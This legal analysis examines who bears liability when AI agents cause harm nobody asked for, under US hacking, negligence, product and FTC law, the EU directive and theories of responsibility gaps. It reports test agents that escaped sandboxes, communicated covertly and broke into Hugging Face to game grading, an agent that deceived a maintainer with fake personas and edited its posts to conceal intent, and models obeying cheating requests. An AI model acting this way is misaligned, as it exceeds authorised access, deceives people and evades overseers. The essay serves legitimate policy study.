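The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so a company gains little by saying that its software acted on its own. But an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation.

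Ferguson himself has argued for a narrow reading of Section 5. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. After he became chairman, the FTC set the order aside. One of its reasons, according to Holland & Knight (2026), was that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool to break the law. This reasoning is close to a foreseeability test. An AI developer under investigation by the FTC, as several now are, could cite it and argue that the company had no reason to know what its AI agent would do.

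The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews themselves, whereas a company that runs its own AI agent has no customer to blame. But Ferguson's remarks in September don't commit the FTC to act whenever an AI agent does harm. In April he had told senators that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He also said in September that it was too early for new laws.

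The White House likewise prefers lawsuits to new rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But some experts doubt that existing American law covers AI agents that act against instructions, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the hacking laws are badly suited to such cases. He agrees that an AI agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, covers only intentional access. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and nobody intended it to, the company that runs it doesn't need to argue that the software acted on its own, because the prosecutor has to prove that somebody meant to break in.

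## When an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for

By the time Ohm spoke to the senators, AI agents had already broken into other people's computers without anyone asking them to. Two incidents happened in July 2026, during tests of how well AI models can hack. OpenAI was testing its own models in one, but in the other a British government body was testing Anthropic's model, so it is harder to say whose job it was to prevent that attack.

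### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents ended up on its servers because they were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents rarely gave up, even when an exercise looked impossible, and began searching for solutions elsewhere.

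OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Over several days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation group METR, told the hearing that roughly 700 of the about 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part in compromising Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they had read online that the grading software would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

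One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join in.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the company's network, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week, but OpenAI connected them to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

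### The attack during a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful models to find out what they could do if misused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took an action on the live internet that AISI had not authorised and that affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

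In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI, the tester, and Anthropic, the developer, shared control over this agent. AISI chose the exercise, opened the internet connection, wrote the instructions and could stop a run at any time. Anthropic had trained the model and built filters to block dangerous hacking, which AISI, as a trusted tester, had switched off for this exercise. Anthropic knew more about the training. AISI was in a position to watch the agent at work, but it had no live monitoring designed for the test, so it discovered only on 28 July what had begun on the 25th.

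How to divide the duty to prevent such attacks is less clear. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI concedes that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but says the need for them was not obvious, partly because of how the developers had trained the models. So AISI was relying on Anthropic's training, and Anthropic can reply that it was relying on AISI, as a professional tester, to contain a model without its filters.

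AISI had also set up the exercise wrongly in a number of runs, so that it appeared solvable only if the agent went beyond its task, and this counts against AISI as the tester. But in some other runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended.

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and an American shop that used the software had lost $50,000. The shop could accuse AISI of opening the internet connection without watching the agent, and Anthropic of supplying a model that deceives people when a task gets hard. A court could hold both liable and divide the loss. But AISI is part of a foreign government, and American courts can usually hear claims against one only under certain exceptions. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed a man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware, because part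 of the wrong had happened abroad. The shop might therefore have to sue AISI in Britain, or recover what it could from Anthropic.

It is easier to see who was responsible in four other incidents, which Anthropic traced to tests built by a single outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The person who set up the test seems the obvious one to blame. But Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a common failure behind all these different mistakes. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American in its article *AI agents went rogue again*.

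### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, a prosecutor would have to show intent on OpenAI's part. At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him and several lawyers who disagree about what follows.

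Substituting an employee for the program works because it supplies an intention. An employee who called an attack "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead would have shown that he knew what he was doing, but the same words from a program don't show what any employee knew. The appeal judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity had treated an AI agent as a tool under this Act, and OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. The access is therefore fairly easy to attribute to OpenAI, but the intention has to come from its staff.

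Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorised. Staff on duty in June knew about suspicious activity in OpenAI's own network, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face until the investigation of 19 and 20 July. American courts have occasionally combined what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge, but this doesn't establish an intention that none of the employees had.

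Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, would not use this Act as it stands to bring a charge. The best precedent for a prosecutor is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and unintentionally crashed computers. The judges upheld his conviction because he had to intend only the unauthorised access, not the damage. But unlike Morris, who wanted his program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI wanted its agents to break into practice targets.

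Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know. The argument has some merit. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI, about one in five, involved unsanctioned actions against outsiders. If a tester repeated 20 of those runs unchanged, and each independently carried that same risk, the chance of at least one more such action would be about 99 per cent. The law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain.

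Courts are reluctant to apply that idea to statistical certainty, though. A builder who puts up 50 skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will be hurt, but he doesn't intend the injury. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a manager who knew that a particular agent had found a way into a particular company's servers and let the test continue. Without such a manager, repeated incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of intent. The Act includes an offence of recklessly causing damage, but the access that leads to the damage must still be intentional.

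Hugging Face could sue under the same Act, but it too would have to prove intent. The section that allows private lawsuits excludes claims for negligently designed software, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to sue OpenAI for building its models or test environment carelessly.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reports. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, so knowledge will be in dispute here too. It also gives the right to sue to the computer's owner or lessee, and OpenAI may well question what the group itself has lost.

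### Claims for compensation

Negligence doesn't require intent. Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million on investigators, repairs and overtime. To recover that money through a negligence claim, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss the law compensates.

The evidence of carelessness is strong. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and let the test continue in June. The company already had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has also written that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. American courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence, so Hugging Face would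 do best to concentrate on what OpenAI knew and could have used before July.

OpenAI would answer that its agents had exploited flaws nobody knew about. It could also say that some of the login details they used were already public, and ask the court to reduce any damages. But the general danger, an agent getting out of a hacking test, was foreseeable once it had happened in a milder form. Showing that other companies tested their models the same way might not help either, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 case, American judges held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them.

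Hugging Face's main problem is that its loss may count as purely financial. In many states, someone who negligently causes that kind of loss to a stranger doesn't have to pay for it. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove away thousands of residents, local businesses sued for their lost income. California's highest court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. There are exceptions, and Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had damaged its servers or data. If the court disagreed, Hugging Face could fail to recover most of the $2 million, even with overwhelming evidence of carelessness. California's ban on the defence that AI acted autonomously would not help, because OpenAI wouldn't need that defence.

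Product liability seems less promising. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, called AI agents "a product", and Ohm listed product liability among the laws that might apply. Hugging Face would have to prove that a product defect caused its loss. But American product liability is aimed at companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, though OpenAI was using it in its own test with reduced safeguards. Product liability also has a similar restriction on financial losses.

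In the British case, Anthropic had at least supplied its model to somebody else, so a victim could call the model's deceptive behaviour a defect. Anthropic would reply that AISI had asked for a model without its usual filters and knew it was dangerous.

#### The agents as employees

Vicarious liability would greatly help Hugging Face if it applied, because an employee who deliberately breaks into a company's servers commits an intentional wrong, and the restriction on financial losses generally doesn't cover intentional wrongs. But Hugging Face would first have to persuade a court that a program can commit a wrong, which Ohm's substitution assumes and current law doesn't accept. It would then have to show that the agents acted within the scope of their work. It could point out that they were doing an exercise OpenAI had set, although by forbidden means.

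OpenAI is vicariously liable for its human employees' carelessness at work. If the staff on duty in June should have stopped the test, the company is liable for their failure to do so. This claim is sound, but it is still a negligence claim, so Hugging Face would have to overcome the same restriction on recovering financial losses.

#### Hacking tests as a dangerous activity

American courts hold people strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful, for harm from abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Testing thousands of hacking agents is certainly uncommon, but Hugging Face suffered no obvious physical harm. A town would have a better claim if an agent had opened its floodgates and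 flooded it.

Hugging Face would also have to argue that care could not have made the test safe enough, which conflicts with its best evidence of negligence. If monitoring would have caught the agents a day early, the remaining danger may not have been so great. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne considers the opposite possibility, that reasonable care cannot remove the risk, and asks whether negligence is then an adequate framework. That depends on how well monitoring works in practice, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made its calculation.

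### Weil's claim

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody liable. The Hugging Face case is a poor test of this because of OpenAI's early warnings, and a case in which the company did everything right would be a better one.

Suppose a small company tests an AI agent it has never released. It hires experts to check that the test environment is isolated, monitors every run and stops the test within a minute of the first alert. The agent still gets out through a flaw that nobody knew about and copies patients' records from a hospital. The hospital spends $300,000 on investigators and letters to its patients. An employee of the company who deliberately copied the records could go to prison.

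No prosecutor could prove that anyone at the company intended the access, so the hacking laws don't apply. A negligence claim fails because the company was careful. Product liability is probably ruled out because the company never sold the agent, and the company can't be vicariously liable because no human committed a wrong. A court might call the test abnormally dangerous, but copying records is not physical harm. The hospital therefore has to bear the $300,000 itself, and Weil is right on these facts.

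Weil's warning applies to fewer cases than it might suggest. If the company had ignored an alert, the hospital could at least argue negligence. If the agent had shut down a ventilator and injured a patient, the restriction on financial losses would not apply, and strict liability would become arguable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. This rule would help the patient more than the hospital, as long as courts limit it to physical harm.

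### The administration's response

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also prefers liability to new rules. But American courts apply a less strict rule than the one Bessent described, and under it the creators of the agent in the hospital case would owe nothing.

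At a White House lunch on 29 September, AI executives signed a statement that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce it, so it may also be legally binding. A company that publicly promises safeguards and doesn't provide them may be deceiving its customers, regardless of what its agents do.

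The FTC has also opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites, it is looking at how the companies control their agents, how they handle consumers' data, and what happened when agents operated outside their test environments. A leak of Hugging Face users' personal data could be the kind of consumer injury that the FTC needs to find a practice unfair, but Hugging Face's bill for investigators is not obviously one.

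On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It acted after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The group warned that it would not tolerate delay or a failure to take responsibility. The demand goes further than liability law, under which a careful company could have no duty to repair anything. But it doesn't give the hospital a claim, and Stanciuc mentions no penalty for a company that refuses.

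### Two bills in Congress

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to clarify the law with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September, and two days later Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it had been introduced.

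Reports differ on how careless a developer would have to be to face liability. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design" by AI companies and "reckless deployment" by users, while Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The difference could decide a case, because a company is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, but it can fail to set reasonable limits because nobody thought of them. OpenAI's staff knew about the June alert, so Hugging Face would have an argument under either standard. AISI says it had not anticipated attacks on real people, which is a better defense against a claim of recklessness than against a claim of unreasonable conduct.

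Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft in early October, would hold developers responsible for harm their AI causes even if they took reasonable care. In the hospital case, the company would owe the $300,000 under Trahan's draft if the final text covers financial losses. Under the senators' bill, the company would owe nothing because it was neither reckless nor unreasonable.

The case for Trahan's approach is that the company profits from the agent and decides whether to run the test. If it has to pay even for unavoidable accidents, it will take their cost into account and may decide that some tests aren't worth the risk. The hospital also wouldn't have to find out what went wrong inside a company whose records it has never seen.

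The draft looks less attractive when someone other than the developer runs the test. AISI opened the internet connection, but a rule that holds only the developer liable would make Anthropic pay. Anthropic might then refuse to let outsiders test its models without filters, and the public would learn less about what they can do. Letting developers recover money from careless testers would reduce this problem, but the senators' bill deals with it more directly because it also covers users.

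Ohm's proposal lies between the two bills. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably still have to prove negligence under such a law, and so would the hospital, unless Congress counted its records system as critical infrastructure.

On 10 October, Trahan's proposal was still a draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of both may have to start again.

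### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

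The directive deals with unpredictable software more directly than American law does. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown it to be likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

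Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent to tidy up her computer, and it deletes 20 years of family photographs. She can claim for the loss because the directive covers data that isn't used professionally. The manufacturer could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but member states may restrict this defence.

Neither Hugging Face nor the hospital could use this directive, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. A patient who suffered a recognised psychological illness after the leak might have a claim. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault.

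In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

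The withdrawn directive would have helped a company like Hugging Face establish causation, but the hospital would have gained little from it. The directive's presumption of causation depended on proof that somebody had been at fault, and in the hospital's case nobody was.

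## Whether naming the software as actor leaves nobody answerable

The hospital whose records an AI agent copied lost $300,000 and had nobody to recover it from. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel predicted that such cases would multiply as machines learned from experience. He imagined an office tower whose elevators learn where passengers are likely to wait. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer says the elevators had changed their own settings since delivery, so it could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

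Matthias's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People answer only for what they could control or foresee.
2. Nobody can control or foresee some of the things that learning machines do.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything itself.
4. So nobody answers for those things.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and none of them concerns what the law calls the machine. A statute that named the elevators as their own operator would not change what the manufacturer could foresee, so a deeming clause can't create this gap. But it can create another one by releasing a person who would otherwise have been answerable and making nobody else answerable instead. Widen and Koopman make this complaint about laws that treat a computer as the driver.

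### Paying for what nobody could control

In Matthias's account, a manufacturer gives the operator control of a machine by explaining in the manual what it will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. But no manual can list everything a machine will do if it changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer seems responsible for the behaviour it has learned.

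This argument is persuasive about blame, but Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the law often makes people pay for things they couldn't control. The delivery driver's employer has to pay, and so would the British insurer in the case of the nurse with the broken leg. A legislature could also make the tower's owner pay for its elevators' mistakes. If the executive's company lost $20,000, it would then only have to prove that the elevators caused the loss.

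Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they couldn't sufficiently control it. That is a good objection to imprisoning the owner but a weaker one to making him pay, because somebody has to bear the $20,000, and he benefits from the elevators and can insure against their errors. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

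So people can owe money for something they could neither control nor foresee if a legal rule makes them liable. The hospital goes unpaid, as Weil warned could happen, because it has no such rule to rely on. Congress could enact one without settling any question about machine minds.

### How much a person has to foresee

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control of their products. Someone who writes every instruction in a program can find and correct every error. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading the numbers stored in it, so engineers have to infer it from tests. If the machine keeps learning while in use, earlier test results may no longer be accurate. It also cannot avoid making mistakes, because it learns by trial and error.

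Many of today's AI agents are hard to predict, even though their training ends before anyone uses them, because a short instruction leaves them to choose most of the steps. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user says she only asked for a report, and the developer says its product has many lawful uses.

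Whether such answers succeed depends partly on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. The elevator manufacturer could not have known that someone would be stuck on the 34th floor that day, but it knew that learning elevators sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias rejects this point in a footnote, arguing that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible.

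That seems wrong when the accusation is carelessness. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 learning elevators and knows that each strands somebody for half an hour about once a year. A $50 override button in each elevator would prevent this. If the manufacturer leaves the button out, it accepts about 1,000 half-hour waits a year to save $50,000. A court could find this careless even if the manufacturer didn't know who would be stranded.

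The general kind of harm must still be foreseeable. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Its manufacturer may never have thought of galloping, but anyone who sells a robot that moves around a home should think about collisions with children. If it were enough to foresee that the machine might do something harmful, every accident would be foreseeable, and courts would be imposing strict liability under the name of negligence.

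### The decision to use the machine

Someone also chose to install elevators that learn. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning in the manual, but he calls this a different point. He also doubts that a safer alternative always exists, because he thinks fixed programs cannot handle tasks as complicated as controlling 16 elevators in a 90-floor tower.

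The point is closer to his argument than he acknowledges. Under American contract law, the workshop owner's intention when she set up her purchasing program already matters. A court could similarly ask whether the tower's owner was careless when he bought the elevators, or when he ignored the first ten complaints about them. He had control over the elevators on those earlier occasions, though not during the executive's half hour on the 34th floor.

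But taking a risk is careless only if the risk was unreasonable. The company in the hospital case took every reasonable precaution. Its decision to run the test may still be a good reason to make the company pay, as Trahan's draft bill might, but it is a poor reason to treat anyone there as a criminal.

### Compensation and retribution

Under current law, a machine cannot answer for anything. A legislature could give it a fund to pay victims, but the fund would not make it a suitable target for blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher distinguishes the problem of compensation from the problem of blame. He thinks the law can fill gaps in compensation fairly easily, with strict liability, vicarious liability or social insurance. He is more concerned about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished.

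Danaher observes that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. Experiments suggest that people prefer punishments that match the seriousness of the wrong and the wrongdoer's guilt, even if they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its injuries. But on the account Danaher uses, someone deserves retribution only if he intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. A robot probably lacks the necessary mental states, and its designers will often have been slightly careless at most. In a team of 300, each engineer also bears only a small share of any blame.

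Suppose the British self-driving car had killed the nurse instead of breaking her leg. The insurer would compensate her family. They might still want someone prosecuted, but the retired teacher was only reading his newspaper, as the manual allowed. If the manufacturer had tested the car properly, a prosecutor would have nobody to charge.

A believer in retribution could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is that people want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. He worries that they may find a scapegoat, or lose respect for courts that offer them no culprit. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution to argue for a system that aims to reduce harm.

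One way to fill the gap would be to treat senior managers like military commanders, who can be punished for their troops' crimes. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed him for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the atrocities. Imprisoning a manager for a break-in she knew nothing about would be unfair for the same reason. The British crime of withholding safety information about self-driving cars avoids this problem because it punishes managers for what they themselves did.

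Danaher's argument applies best when everyone has been careful. It is much less convincing when staff knew about a serious danger and ignored it, because then somebody may deserve punishment, and the difficulty is identifying who.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems work together, has almost the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame for an automated system's failure often lands on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

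She discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made the right action seem wrong. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

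French investigators described a combination of causes, including poor training and the way the system gave information to the crew. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish also points to a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. The rule hasn't changed for decades, while automation has taken over most of the flying.

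The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish's point is that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and by the time newspapers reported the story, investigators had already found a software error after months of work.

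Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and says that legal liability is beyond the scope of her article, though she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and legal rules. Her theory is compatible with Danaher's, because people may choose a scapegoat when they can't find anyone who deserves the blame.

### The prosecution in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at 45 miles an hour. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber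 had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the person behind the wheel, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency brakes.

That person, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her personal phone, failed to watch the road. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent them. The other contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault,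 and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to bring criminal charges. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought nobody senior at Uber had been criminally careless or doubted that she could prove it. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

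Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

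Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had much more control than the Air France pilots had over their sensors, since she only had to look up. But Uber had made her attention the last safeguard. An article in Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the testing unit had no separate safety division. One of Vasquez's lawyers argued that such a crash was bound to happen after the second employee had gone.

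It was therefore reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, but harder to justify holding only her responsible. A clause naming the driving system as the driver would probably not have changed this. The case against her was that she had failed to watch the road, which was her job no matter who the law called the driver. The clause also would not have provided evidence about the managers who removed the second employee.

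### Experiments on blame

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people blame the nearest human for harm involving a machine, or excuse someone because a machine came between that person and the harm. Their experiments measure what ordinary people say and do, often for small sums of money. They do not measure court outcomes, because participants do not hear weeks of evidence or a judge's instructions about negligence. They also do not measure the effect of a statute's wording. To test that, researchers could describe the same crash to two groups of mock jurors and tell only one group that the law names the car's software as the driver.

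Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, told participants about fatal accidents in cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, as the software and Vasquez did in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would react too weakly to defective software, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

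People may be more lenient towards someone who hands over the whole task. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own score or a substitute's would count towards another person's payment. The substitute was another participant for one group, and for the other an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then reward or punish the decision by raising or lowering the first participant's earnings.

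Participants who had relied on an algorithm fared significantly better than those who had relied on a person when the substitute did badly, but no differently when it did well. They don't seem to have expected this, since they were no more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. A company that noticed the pattern could take advantage of it.

Together, these two experiments suggest that a manager who gives a whole task to a machine may escape blame that falls on the employee who has to watch it. Neither experiment tested this directly, and Feier and colleagues cite studies that point the other way, in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI system less than humans who worked without one.

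A newer experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), found that participants considered selfish people who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but punished both equally. This differs from the result for delegation, perhaps because advice leaves the final decision with a human being.

### Experiments on dishonesty

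Delegation can also change how people behave before any harm occurs. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which participants privately see ten die rolls and report the results. They earn one cent for each point they report, so an honest participant makes about 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a six makes 60.

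In the first study, the researchers divided 597 people into four groups. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Another group had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and about 75 per cent gave honest instructions. A third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

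A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the proportions who were honest with each kind of machine were very similar to those in the first study. The researchers think a dial lets people obtain a lie without asking for one. The nursery's instruction to water its seedlings "as cheaply as possible" was similar, although the nursery wanted nothing illegal. The result is worrying for a law that requires knowledge or intent, because someone who turned the dial towards profit could say that she had never told the machine to cheat.

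When the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, they no longer found evidence that people requested more cheating from the machine. Of the four language models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. The 975 people who acted as the human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned more by obeying.

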